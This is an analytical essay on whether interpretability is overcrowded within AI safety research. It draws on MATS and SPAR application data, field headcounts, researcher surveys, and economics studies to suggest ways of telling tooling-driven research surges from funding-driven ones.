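| 6 (Summer 2024) | 1,184 | about 90 | 13 | 7.6% | 35% of fellows (target) |
| 7 (Winter 2024–25) | 878 | 77 | 11 | 8.8% | 23% of fellows |
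| 8 (Summer 2025) | 1,454 | 98 | 15 | 6.7% | 15% of posters |
| 9 (Winter 2026) | 1,296 | 87 | 15 | 6.7% | 31% of posters |
| 10 (Summer 2026) | 2,210 | 120 | 18 | 5.4% | – |

Completed applications rose by 87% between cohorts 6 and 10, while places rose by a third. Both winter programmes drew fewer applications than the summer before, so the 150% growth from Winter 2024–25 to Summer 2026 partly reflects the season.

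The acceptance rate also depends on what counts as an application. For Summer 2025, MATS reported accepting 4.3% of everyone who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The rate was 33% in Summer 2022, when MATS first took open applications. Getting in has become much harder, but these totals cover every topic, so they don't show whether interpretability contributed.

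### Competition by topic

MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* comes closest to measuring applicants per place for each topic. A stream is a mentor or group of mentors with its own fellows. In Summer 2026, applicants who passed the early screening chose which streams to apply to, and each stream then ranked the people it wanted. The analysis groups the streams by topic and counts the applicants ranked by at least one stream.

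| Topic | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Ranked | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 41 | 6.8% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 60 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 59 | 9.4% |

Interpretability had the fewest applicants of the three topics, but it also had the fewest streams to apply to and the most competition. The lower stated interest therefore doesn't show that it had become less popular.

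A ranked applicant got either an offer or a spot on the waiting list. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 126 of the 189 people ranked across the whole programme got offers. If two thirds of the ranked applicants in each topic also got offers, there were about 22 applicants per offer in interpretability, 17 in evaluations and 16 in control.

The gap could be due to chance, since a difference at least this big would appear about one time in eleven even if interpretability and control streams were equally selective. The table also leaves out Nanda's stream, because he runs his own selection process. For Winter 2026 he planned to take about 32 people into an online training phase and about eight of them into the main programme. If his stream is as popular as his standing in the field suggests, including it would make interpretability look even more competitive.

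The three groups of applicants overlap heavily. Their sizes add up to 1,930, but only 804 people reached the stage of applying to streams according to one analysis, or 1,059 according to another. Even with the higher number, the average applicant applied in nearly two of the three topics. One stream counts under both interpretability and control, which adds a little to the overlap. Many of the 604 people who applied to interpretability streams were evidently willing to work on something else. This makes it harder to treat 604 as a count of interpretability enthusiasts, and suggests that a programme could redirect many newcomers just by offering them places in other topics.

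Redirecting newcomers away from interpretability might not spare them competition, and those who switched to policy would have faced more of it. In the same funnel data, the policy and strategy track had 445 applicants and 17 offers, or 26 applicants per offer. The empirical track, which includes interpretability, control and evaluations, had 1,683 applicants and 107 offers, or 16 per offer. Applicants could choose several tracks, and someone who chose both and got an offer from an empirical stream counts as a success in both, so the real odds of getting a policy place were, if anything, worse than 17 in 445.

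The odds also vary by applicant. The analysis of the three topics estimates how strongly an applicant's scores predict a ranking. Mathematical skill was the best predictor in interpretability, well ahead of software engineering, but made little difference in control. The interpretability estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 41 ranked applicants, though it fits Nanda's warning against treating researchers as interchangeable. A strong mathematician may find it easier to get into an interpretability stream than the average of 22 to 1 suggests.

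### Counting projects at SPAR

Data from SPAR, a part-time remote programme, provide a check on the data from MATS. SPAR's Spring 2026 list has 137 projects, each proposed by one or more mentors and labelled with topic tags. Nineteen projects (14%) are tagged "mechanistic interpretability". Another six are tagged "developmental interpretability", the study of how a model's internal structure forms during training, which brings the total to 18% of the list.

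| Tag | Projects | Share of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 32 | 23% |
| Either interpretability tag | 25 | 18% |
| International governance | 22 | 16% |
| Evaluations | 20 | 15% |
| AI security | 19 | 14% |

A project can have several tags, so the shares overlap. "Alignment" is also a much looser label than the others, and covers everything from reward functions to what models do without a prompt.

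Some of the tags are doubtful. Two of the "developmental interpretability" projects are about making a model's outputs reproducible, so that outsiders can verify which computations were run. Four projects that work with a model's internals have neither interpretability tag. Two of these are about steering vectors and have only the tag "chain of thought", since SPAR has no tag for steering. Removing the two doubtful projects and adding the four gives 27 projects, or 20%, so the errors nearly cancel out.

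Interpretability's share depends more on which projects the total includes. SPAR covers biosecurity and diplomacy as well as machine learning, with projects on mirror bacteria and on agreements between the United States and China. Leaving out the 32 projects tagged "biosecurity" or "international governance" raises the share of the original 25 interpretability projects from 18% to 24%. That is close to interpretability's 23% share of MATS fellows in Winter 2024–25, and below its 28% share of safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences.

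All of this describes the available mentors. SPAR's list doesn't give the number of applicants to each project, so readers can't tell whether two people or 40 wanted to join the project on one-layer networks.

### Applicants follow the mentors

Newcomers can apply only to the mentors a programme has chosen. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that of the 108 people who accepted an offer for Summer 2026, only 40 (37%) joined the stream they had ranked first. Another 18 joined a stream they had not ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a list of preferences. Many applicants also applied to streams they had initially expressed no interest in. A fellow may therefore end up working on a topic simply because it had a place available.

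Even a place in a particular stream doesn't always determine a fellow's research topic. The largest joint stream in Summer 2026 had mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, who pitched dozens of projects after the fellows arrived. Fellows had about a week to try projects before stating their preferences, so someone who joined this general stream could end up studying activations. Nanda's interpretability stream invited work that only reads or edits a model's chain of thought, if that was the right tool for the problem, so a fellow there could complete a project without studying activations.

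Almost all the ARENA course projects that Segerie counted were on interpretability, a much larger share than in any MATS cohort described here. The ARENA projects may be closer to what newcomers choose when they don't need a mentor's agreement. But what the course teaches also influences its students, so their projects are not a neutral measure of interest either.

Applicants per place has a similar weakness, because a programme can raise it by offering fewer places. MATS cut its interpretability fellows from about 28 to 18 in a year. If the same number of people had applied both times, applicants per place would have risen by about 54%. Some of the competition in Summer 2026 may therefore come from MATS's decision to rebalance rather than from growing interest.

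A high ratio of applicants to places matters to someone deciding where to apply. If 22 people compete for a place, whoever gets it has probably displaced somebody almost as good, and so has added less than their own research output would suggest. But the ratio reflects a shortage of places at one programme, which would exist even if the field badly needed more interpretability research. In that case, the sensible response would be to fund more places.

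Programmes can also cause growth that later appears in paper counts. One MATS mentor credited an early cohort with the whole line of work on steering vectors, so mentoring, rather than tools or money, could explain a surge.

MATS defines its autumn 2026 tracks largely by method, and its "empirical" track combines interpretability with control, evaluations, red-teaming and several other topics. Extending the MATS series on interpretability's share will therefore require sorting the streams or finished projects by hand. Even then, the figures will leave out people who already work in the field and have no reason to apply. Only headcounts and surveys of working researchers can cover them.

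## What do headcounts and surveys show?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) lists about 70 organisations and university groups that do technical AI safety research, estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each had, and gives each a single category. This was quicker than dividing each person's working week between topics, as an ideal headcount would.

The first version of the list, from September 2025, came to 645 FTEs. After a reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, McAleese lowered the total to 629. Three of the organisations had closed in 2024, so 604 FTEs remained active.

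| Category | Active FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Language-model safety | 82 | 14% |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | 5% |
| Twelve smaller categories | 81 | 13% |

Interpretability is the largest category with a definite subject. Its 122 FTEs are 20% of the active total, or 19% of the full list. The miscellaneous category covers topics as different as scalable oversight and jailbreaks, so an HHI calculated from this table would be a poor measure of concentration.

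AI control, one of the smaller categories, has 11 FTEs. Interpretability has 11 times as many by this count, but it had 73 times as many papers as control at the three big machine-learning conferences. The smaller gap in headcount supports the suspicion that control researchers mostly publish elsewhere, though it is still a large gap.

### One label for each organisation

McAleese counted all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs as working on interpretability, although the company also does other safety research. Without Anthropic, interpretability accounts for 82 of 564 FTEs, or 14.5%.

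The count errs in the opposite direction for Google DeepMind. All 30 of its FTEs are under miscellaneous research, even though McAleese told a reader that they include its mechanistic interpretability team. Interpretability's share of the 604 would be 14% if nobody at Anthropic or Google DeepMind worked on it, and 25% if everyone at both companies did. If, more plausibly, half of Anthropic's people and a third of Google DeepMind's do, the share is 19%, which is close to the original figure only because the two errors cancel out.

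Steering has no separate category. Arb Research has both a "pragmatic interpretability" agenda, which covers steering and probing, and an activation engineering agenda, so even a more detailed headcount could place the same person under either one.

The list is also unreliable for past years, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it was founded. One reader thought the estimate of about 50 FTEs for 2015 was too high and would have guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed, and pointed out that the method counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The same method puts interpretability at 0% of the field in 2020 and 15% in 2021, because Anthropic was founded in 2021 and no older organisation has the interpretability label.

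Grouping organisations by founding year and counting their current staff avoids that assumption. The 15 organisations founded in 2024 have 83 FTEs, and 57 of those (69%) are at six interpretability organisations. The largest is Goodfire, with 29. None of the five organisations founded in 2025 is labelled as an interpretability organisation. New interpretability organisations therefore came in a burst, but the list can't show how many people older organisations moved onto or off the topic.

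### Who is missing?

A researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. The researcher said this left out many academics who do safety work without the label, and that the list also lacked many Chinese groups, some of which do use it. The researcher estimated that the center had 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, compared with the 10 on the list. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40.

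McAleese found organisations for the list using an AI search tool and then visited their websites. The staff numbers came from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, but each was ultimately "an intuitive guess". McAleese acknowledged that the list was only a proxy for the size of the field and asked readers to name missing groups.

A third reader noted that McAleese's 2022 estimates showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the new ones show more than 100 for the same year. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people missed in earlier counts, the current total is probably 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that the revision came partly from the simpler assumption about past staff, which raises the early figures even if no new people are found.

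Suppose the list does miss as many people as it includes. Interpretability's share would fall to 10% if none of the missing people worked on it, and rise to 27% if a third of them did. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, since the missing academics could include both jailbreak researchers and people who have studied the internals of language models for years.

Arb Research's estimates suggest that McAleese's count misses people both inside and outside interpretability. Arb Research's figures for reverse engineering and sparse coding alone add up to more than McAleese's figure for all of interpretability. Arb Research also puts 500 or more FTEs in iterative alignment, and McAleese's count includes nothing comparable. Adding 500 people to McAleese's total, with nothing else changed, would cut interpretability's share to 11%.

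The list also undercounts people who are in the field only briefly. It gives MATS 20 FTEs, all under miscellaneous research, but MATS had 98 fellows in summer 2025, some of them working on interpretability. The mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS that December drew about as many people as McAleese counted in the whole technical field, though many may have come only out of curiosity.

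The headcount is therefore consistent with a share between about a tenth and somewhat over a quarter of the field. Most of the paper counts fall within that range, so the headcount does little to settle their disagreements.

### Popular, promising or short of people

Surveys can ask researchers what they work on, what they think is promising, or where one more person should go. The answers can easily differ. Someone might work on evaluations because they found a job there, believe that interpretability has the best chance of making AI safe, and advise a newcomer to work on control because so few people do. Only the advice to the newcomer is evidence about crowding, but most surveys of the field have asked what is promising.

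FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 people in AI safety between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer looked for a range of opinions and backgrounds, preferred senior people, and chose those who were easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organisation known for theoretical work, was available. Among other questions, the interviewer asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, and how.

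Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular answer, with six votes, although two people spoke against it. Testing models from the outside and governance research got four votes each, and steering vectors got only an honourable mention. The wording varied between interviews, and a count of six means only that at least six people raised the point. With 17 interviewees, a two-vote lead is weak evidence of a real difference in popularity.

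The supporters had different reasons. Nanda called mechanistic interpretability "big if true", a gamble that could fail because networks may have no structure that people can understand. Evan Hubinger thought it close to essential because, without looking inside a model, researchers can't tell whether a change to its training made deception more or less likely.

Two interviewees, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, addressed crowding without being asked about it. Both thought outside testing should get more effort relative to mechanistic interpretability than it was getting at the time. Cotra argued that outside testing was already making progress and might provide 85% of what is needed. People hoped interpretability could provide all of it, but it had made no comparable progress and there might not be time to wait. This argument depends on how long the field has, so someone who expects advanced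 AI to arrive later could accept the reasoning and still want more interpretability research.

### A survey of 125 alignment researchers

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), of AE Studio, reached more people in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They recruited about 125 alignment researchers by posting a questionnaire on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each response from someone with current grant funding for alignment research. The response rate can't be calculated because the invitation was open. Going by MATS's estimate of the field's size at around that time, the sample may have covered about a quarter of technical researchers.

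Respondents rated groups of research directions, taken from the first edition of Arb Research's review, on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". They rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by practical ways of controlling or training models, then getting AI to do the alignment work. They rated theory lowest.

The groups were broad. One combined deception, model editing, value alignment and the robustness of a model's goals. The group that ranked first combined evaluations and interpretability, so the result doesn't show how interpretability would have ranked alone.

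Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how the community would rate each group, and the predictions were accurate. Respondents tended to disagree that current research covered the plausible approaches well. That is closer to a complaint about concentration, but it doesn't show which topic they thought should have fewer people. A respondent could hold that view and still want more work on interpretability, if the neglected approaches were kinds of interpretability.

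Berg and colleagues suspected that people favoured evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. They called the two a "local optimum", better than similar strategies but not the best overall. That may be right, but the ratings don't test it. AE Studio also has an interest in the conclusion, since it works on neglected approaches and expects most of them to fall into the unpopular theory group.

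One forum reader gave up on the questionnaire because it was long, and suspected that busy senior people had done the same, leaving a mostly junior sample. Berg and colleagues answered that about three quarters of respondents had done alignment research for more than a year, and that respondents came from places including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. Most respondents were therefore not beginners, but neither figure measures whether interpretability researchers were more likely than others to respond.

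### What would another $10 million buy?

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked about much narrower topics. It divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. The team invited 515 people, starting with researchers who were first authors on important papers in each area, and 53 of them (about 10%) rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated the areas within them.

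Respondents gave each area two ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For importance, they judged whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they judged whether about $10 million in additional funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to rank the 76 areas with enough answers.

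The interpretability category contained seven areas, and between six and eight people gave each rating.

| Area | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Transparency (documentation and auditing) | 29 | 4.13 | 3.63 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (what a model knows but doesn't tell) | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
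| Explainability | 40 | 4.00 | 3.43 |
| Developmental interpretability | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 |
| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 |
| Feature and circuit analysis, including steering | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 |

Work on features, circuits and steering vectors, which critics of interpretability usually have in mind, ranked last of the seven. Checking whether the methods work and putting them to use ranked first. Among all 76 areas, monitoring AI agents ranked fourth and control mechanisms for untrusted models ranked 15th. If these experts are right, whether interpretability is crowded depends a great deal on which part of it a newcomer would join.

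Features and circuits received a low average rating, but the seven raters disagreed sharply about this area. Only one other area in the survey produced more disagreement. The published average and variance for the importance of features and circuits are possible only if at least one rater gave a 1 and at least two gave a 5. With so few raters and so much disagreement, one more response could easily have produced a different average. By contrast, validating interpretability methods was among the five areas with the most agreement.

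The tractability question is close to a question about crowding, because it is about what additional resources would achieve. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per researcher per year, $10 million would pay for 25 people for two years, a fifth as many as McAleese counted in all of interpretability. But experts may give a low rating because they expect little from 25 more people in a crowded area where hundreds already work, or because the problem is so hard that even the first 25 would have made no progress. The area with the lowest average tractability rating (2.33), a study of the mathematics of training, was presumably not crowded with safety researchers.

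The survey closed before the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic announced that they were shifting towards practical uses. The experts had rated that kind of work highest, but the teams gave their own reasons for the shift.

### The question about the next dollar

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on existential risks, asked attendees which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources. Each person could choose up to three from a list of 14. Only 15% of the 58 who answered chose technical AI safety research, ranking it tenth. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

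These attendees apparently saw a greater need for people who deal with governments and companies than for more technical researchers. They may have been thinking of interpretability when they passed over technical research, but the organisers grouped all technical research into one option, so the result can't show whether interpretability is crowded compared with control or evaluations, which is what most of the dispute is about.

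The organisers also chose whom to invite. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the attendees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk, and that the reading list promoted some of the views that later did well in the survey. The organisers replied that many attendees had formed their opinions long before, and had probably answered before reading the material.

The same critic objected to another survey question, which asked whether each type of risk should get more or fewer resources. Some people would assume a fixed budget, where more for one cause means less for another. Others would imagine the whole budget growing and vote for more of everything. A question about where researchers should go is ambiguous in the same way for anyone who, like Nanda, wants more people throughout AI safety.

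### Do researchers favour their own topic?

People who work on a topic may be more willing to answer survey questions about it, and they probably rate it more highly than outsiders do, so a survey can make a topic look promising just because many people work on it.

Imagine a field with 60 interpretability researchers and 20 control researchers. Everyone rates their own topic 5 and the other topic 3.

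| | Interpretability | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating if all 80 answer | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Average rating if 30 interpretability and 5 control researchers answer | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Average rating from people who work on the other topic | 3 | 3 |

Interpretability leads by one point when everyone answers, although the two groups have the same attitudes. When interpretability researchers are also twice as likely to respond, the lead grows to 1.4 points. Splitting the answers by what each respondent works on removes the effect (last row).

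Outsiders' ratings of a topic may be too low for the same reason that insiders' ratings are too high. People often choose a topic because they think it is promising, so outsiders include everyone who considered the topic and decided against it. Comparing outsiders' ratings across topics is safer than treating any of them as the true value. Researchers who have switched topics would be especially useful respondents, since they have worked on both and have less reason to defend the one they left.

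None of these surveys allows a proper version of the test.

- *Big Picture AI Safety* comes closest in one respect, because the text names all 17 interviewees and anyone could look up what they worked on. But the tallies don't say who cast which vote.
- Berg and colleagues published their anonymised data along with a tool for filtering it. The background questions they describe concern people's roles, experience and employers. An employer is a poor guide to a person's topic, as McAleese's treatment of Anthropic shows.
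- O'Brien and colleagues collected answers anonymously, and say they can't check whether experts favoured their own research. They suggest that a future survey should record each person's expertise.

O'Brien and colleagues reduced the problem by asking people to rate only what they knew. If all specialists inflate their own areas by about the same amount, the ranking is unaffected. But the instruction also left almost no outsiders to compare them with, and specialists in one category may be more generous than those in another. Respondents were willing to give high ratings, since 52 of the 53 gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both questions. The low average marks for features and circuits from people who chose the interpretability category are therefore notable, because self-interest would have pushed those marks up.

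A better survey would record each respondent's main topic and any earlier ones, then ask which topic a capable newcomer with no strong preference should join, assuming the total number of researchers stays fixed. If only researchers outside interpretability recommended other topics, they might just be favoring their own. If most interpretability researchers also recommended other topics, that would be good evidence that they consider interpretability crowded.

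Getting enough answers would be the hard part. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 20 percentage points. If someone invited all 122 interpretability researchers on McAleese's list and got the same response rate as O'Brien and colleagues, about 13 would reply.

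## How could a tooling-driven surge be told from a funding-driven one?

Interpretability preprints and steering papers each grew about 2.6-fold in 2025, and the headcounts and surveys don't explain why. If earmarked money set off the rise, a funder who thinks the topic is crowded could move much of the effort elsewhere, but cutting its interpretability grants would change little if people came because free tools had made experiments easier to run.

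### What each explanation predicts

A free tool could lead to new preprints within months, because a first steering result can take less than an hour with a good library. The tool most helps people held back by cost, namely newcomers and small teams without funding. They would work on the models the tool supports, and most would cite it.

Funding takes longer than new tools to have an effect, because funders have to invite and choose proposals, and recipients have to hire before the research can start. Output would rise a year or more after the grants, mostly among recipients, whose papers would acknowledge the funder.

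| Sign | If tools caused the surge | If money caused it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Within months of a release | A year or more after the grants | Preprint dates, release dates, grant records |
| Authors | Newcomers, small unfunded teams | Grant recipients and their staff | Authors' earlier papers, employers |
| Models studied | Those the tool supports | Any, including ones that are expensive to run | Descriptions of experiments |
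| Credit | Papers cite the tool | Papers thank the funder | Reference lists, published code, acknowledgements |
| Jobs | No new posts needed | New posts come before new papers | Job adverts, staff pages |
| Later years | The rise outlasts any grant | The rise fades if the grants end | Counts over several years |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. A researcher who could have written the code in a week will still cite the library, so a citation doesn't show that the paper depended on it. Acknowledgements have the same weakness, and forum posts often lack them. Few of the safety papers from the 2026 conferences had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder, but many of the others may have had ordinary university funding.

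### An interrupted time series

An interrupted time series is a before-and-after comparison that allows for growth already under way. Suppose a free steering library comes out at the end of month 6. The counts below are invented.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering papers | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
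| Earlier trend, continued | | | | | | | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Papers on a topic with no new tool | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 |

Steering goes from an average of 12.5 papers a month to 25, so a simple comparison would credit the library with doubling the output. But steering was already gaining one paper a month. The analyst fits a line to months 1–6, extends it to month 12 and subtracts it from the real counts. The gap is 4 papers in month 7 and grows to 9 in month 12, for a total of 39. With t for the month,

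papers = 9 + t + [4 + (t − 7)]

where the part in square brackets applies only from month 7. The 4 is an immediate jump, and t − 7 is the faster growth that follows. A useful tool should produce at least one of these soon after its release. A grant programme that began in the same month should leave the line straight for about a year.

The analyst has to assume that the old trend would have continued without the library, and even the shape of that trend is uncertain. Counts that rise from 10 to 15 fit a straight line, but they fit steady growth of a little over 8% a month almost as well, which is about how fast interpretability preprints grew in 2025. At that rate, there would have been about 120 steering papers in months 7–12 without the library, compared with 111 on the straight line, so the library's apparent effect would be about a quarter smaller.

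### Adding a topic that got no tool

A difference-in-differences comparison uses a second topic to remove the effect of anything that influences both. If a conference deadline falls in month 9, papers on both topics will probably increase. In the table, the topic with no new tool rises by 6, from an average of 20.5 papers a month to 26.5, while steering rises by 12.5. The library's estimated effect is the difference, 12.5 − 6 = 6.5 papers a month. Over six months that makes 39, the same total as before, because the other topic kept to its earlier trend.

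The estimate that the library added 6.5 papers a month assumes that both topics would have risen by the same amount without it. The earlier months partly support this, since both topics were gaining one paper a month. But steering was growing faster in percentage terms (50% from month 1 to month 6, compared with 28%). An analyst who assumed equal percentage growth would expect steering to reach only 16.2 papers a month without the library, and would credit the library with 8.8 instead.

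People who switch topics cause a different error. If the library draws two papers a month away from the comparison topic, that topic rises by only 4 and the estimate goes up to 8.5, because the analyst counts each switch twice, as a gain for steering and as a loss for the comparison topic. This is a real risk in AI safety, since many MATS applicants were willing to work on several topics. Governance would probably lose fewer people to steering than AI control would, but it is also less likely to have followed the same trend as steering in the first place.

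### Why both designs are weak here

The best natural experiments are tool releases whose timing is unrelated to interest in the topic. Developers have good reason to build tools for methods that people are already starting to use, so growth might have sped up even without the release. Counts from the months just before the release can reveal this, but not if interest began to rise only a few weeks earlier.

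Few tools have been released, so it is hard to rule out chance. Suppose one topic gets a tool and nine others don't. The analyst can repeat the calculation for each of the nine, pretending that it got the tool, to see how large an effect turns up by chance. Even if the topic with the tool shows the largest effect of the ten, a useless tool would produce that result one time in ten. Collecting more papers on the same ten topics wouldn't lower that probability.

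The biggest difficulty is that several other causes tend to appear around the same time as the tool. A landmark paper often comes out with its code, so the idea and the tool have the same date. Within a few months, a course may add the method to its next round, a mentor may bring a group of fellows to it, and a company may start hiring for it.

The best way to tell a tooling-driven surge from a funding-driven one is probably to compare models. If someone publishes pretrained SAEs for one open-weight model but not for another of similar size, the SAEs should mainly increase work on the first, while a famous paper or a new mentor should increase work on both. Papers on the supported model might rise from 10 to 25 while papers on the other fall from 10 to 5. The supported model gains 15 papers but the total rises by only 10, so at least a third of the gain is work that shifted from the other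 model. Counting only papers on the supported model would overstate the surge.

### What happened when engineered mice became cheap

Economists found a cleaner case in mouse genetics. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of engineered laboratory mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Its licence required academics to report their progress every year and entitled DuPont to revenue from any commercial product. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements that replaced these terms with a one-page form for academic researchers. The terms for mice made in other ways didn't change, and most of those mice were already openly available.

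*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked 2,171 mice through citations to the paper that first described each one. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite that paper, so the citations show who used it and for what. The agreements covered 130 of the mice, and the rest served as controls. The team ran a difference-in-differences comparison in percentages, adjusted for the age of each paper, and allowed two years for new work to appear.

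After those two years, citations to the 130 papers were 30% higher than the comparison would predict. The gain was 22% in the first three years and 43% later. The overall gain was larger for Cre-lox mice (47%), which had been hard to get, than for Onco mice (27%), which a non-profit repository was already distributing. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while those by earlier users rose by 13%, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

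This is what a tooling-driven surge should look like, including the newcomers. The evidence that access caused the surge is fairly strong, because researchers hadn't expected the agreements when they came and Murray and colleagues found no significant rise beforehand. But with only 130 mice, their year-by-year estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small earlier rise.

Cheaper access also broadened the research. The number of subject keywords new to research on a given mouse rose by 26%, while the number already in use did not rise. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains why this might happen. A lab with an unusual idea won't pay a high fee for an experiment that may lead nowhere, so expensive access favours researchers who already have the mice and stay within a narrow speciality. The final version of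 the mouse study (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) also reported that the agreements had not reduced the creation of new mice.

These results give reason to doubt that free tools must narrow interpretability research. But they concern the variety of work done with each mouse. If many of the newcomers left the same small field, biology as a whole could have become more concentrated. A free SAE library could likewise make SAE papers more varied while drawing people away from AI control.

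### How much money moves a scientist

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much it costs to change a scientist's direction. The NIH lets scientists propose almost any topic in biomedicine, but it also sets money aside for topics it chooses and invites applications. Myers used an algorithm to score how closely each invitation matched each scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare terms. Scientists applied in only about one in 1,800 of the roughly 20 million scientist-invitation pairs. They were more likely to apply when more money was on offer and when the invitation better matched their past work. Myers compared these two effects to estimate how much extra money would make up for a worse match.

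Researchers needed a fourfold increase in expected funding to move one standard deviation further from their past work. The abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine next and testing one against a monkey relative of HIV. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to past work had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

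If AI safety researchers respond similarly, a funding-driven surge should consist mostly of people already working on nearby topics and newcomers with little to give up. An influx of established researchers from distant fields soon after a modest grant programme would suggest another cause.

Funders also choose topics for reasons that distort a before-and-after comparison. NIH staff told Myers that they often used these invitations to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. But funders can also respond to existing interest. After the Zika outbreak, the US Congress asked for research on the virus, and one NIH invitation included a Zika vaccine. The comparison will understate the effect of grants for topics that scientists were avoiding and overstate the effect of grants for topics already on the rise.

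### When money pays for the tools

A grant can also pay for a tool. One of the invitations Myers reproduces offered money for new technologies to study microbes in the human body. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011) recommends more spending of this kind. It found that a genetic link to disease strongly influenced which human proteins scientists studied, but the availability of research tools had a "dominating influence". Scientists became much less reluctant to study neglected proteins once the tools existed.

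In interpretability, a company or charity could pay for the computing power to train SAEs and then release the trained SAEs for free. The surge that followed would show every sign of being tooling-driven, including unfunded newcomers who cite the tool, but funding would have started it, so both explanations would be true.

It would still be useful to compare the effects of spending on tools and on salaries. Suppose a funder spends $500,000 on a tool, and a comparison of models the tool supports with models it doesn't suggests that it led to 50 extra papers, while the same amount spent on salaries leads to 10. If the papers are of similar quality, a funder worried about crowding might do better to build tools for a neglected topic than to pay people to leave a popular one.

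### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is named after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) showed that sensible people can make the same mistake even when their information is accurate.

In one example, five researchers each choose one of five projects, then choose again once everyone has seen the results. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Researchers who pick the same project each get its full value. If they know nothing beforehand, they each try a different project. In 67% of cases, at least one project is worth 15, and everyone then moves to it. Researchers earn an average of 14.6 each over the two rounds.

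Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Staying with it for both rounds yields 6 + 6 = 12. An unknown project yields 3.6 on average in the first round. In the second round, the researcher either keeps a project worth 15 (a 20% chance) or returns to the one worth 6, for an average of 7.8. Exploring therefore yields 11.4 in total, which is worse for the individual than staying. All five researchers stay with the known project, nobody finds one worth 15, and each gets 12 instead of 14.6.

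In a test of this, 180 people played 720 rounds of a similar game in groups of five. Revealing a medium-value prize at the start cut the chance of finding the best one by 56% and the group's earnings by 5%. The effect was weaker when only three players could profit from the same prize, and it disappeared when only one could.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found the same pattern in the search for genes that cause disease. For diseases where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than for diseases where they had found only weak candidates, and the average delay was 2.8 years. In Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, a 1982 study found a moderate link to one gene and drew attention away from others. Scientists did not identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999.

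Diseases with promising early genes may differ from the rest in other ways, so the team also ran a test that relied on chance. Genes that humans share with mice are cheaper to study, and scientists tend to study them first. Whether those genes look promising for a particular disease is largely luck. The result held when the team used only this chance variation.

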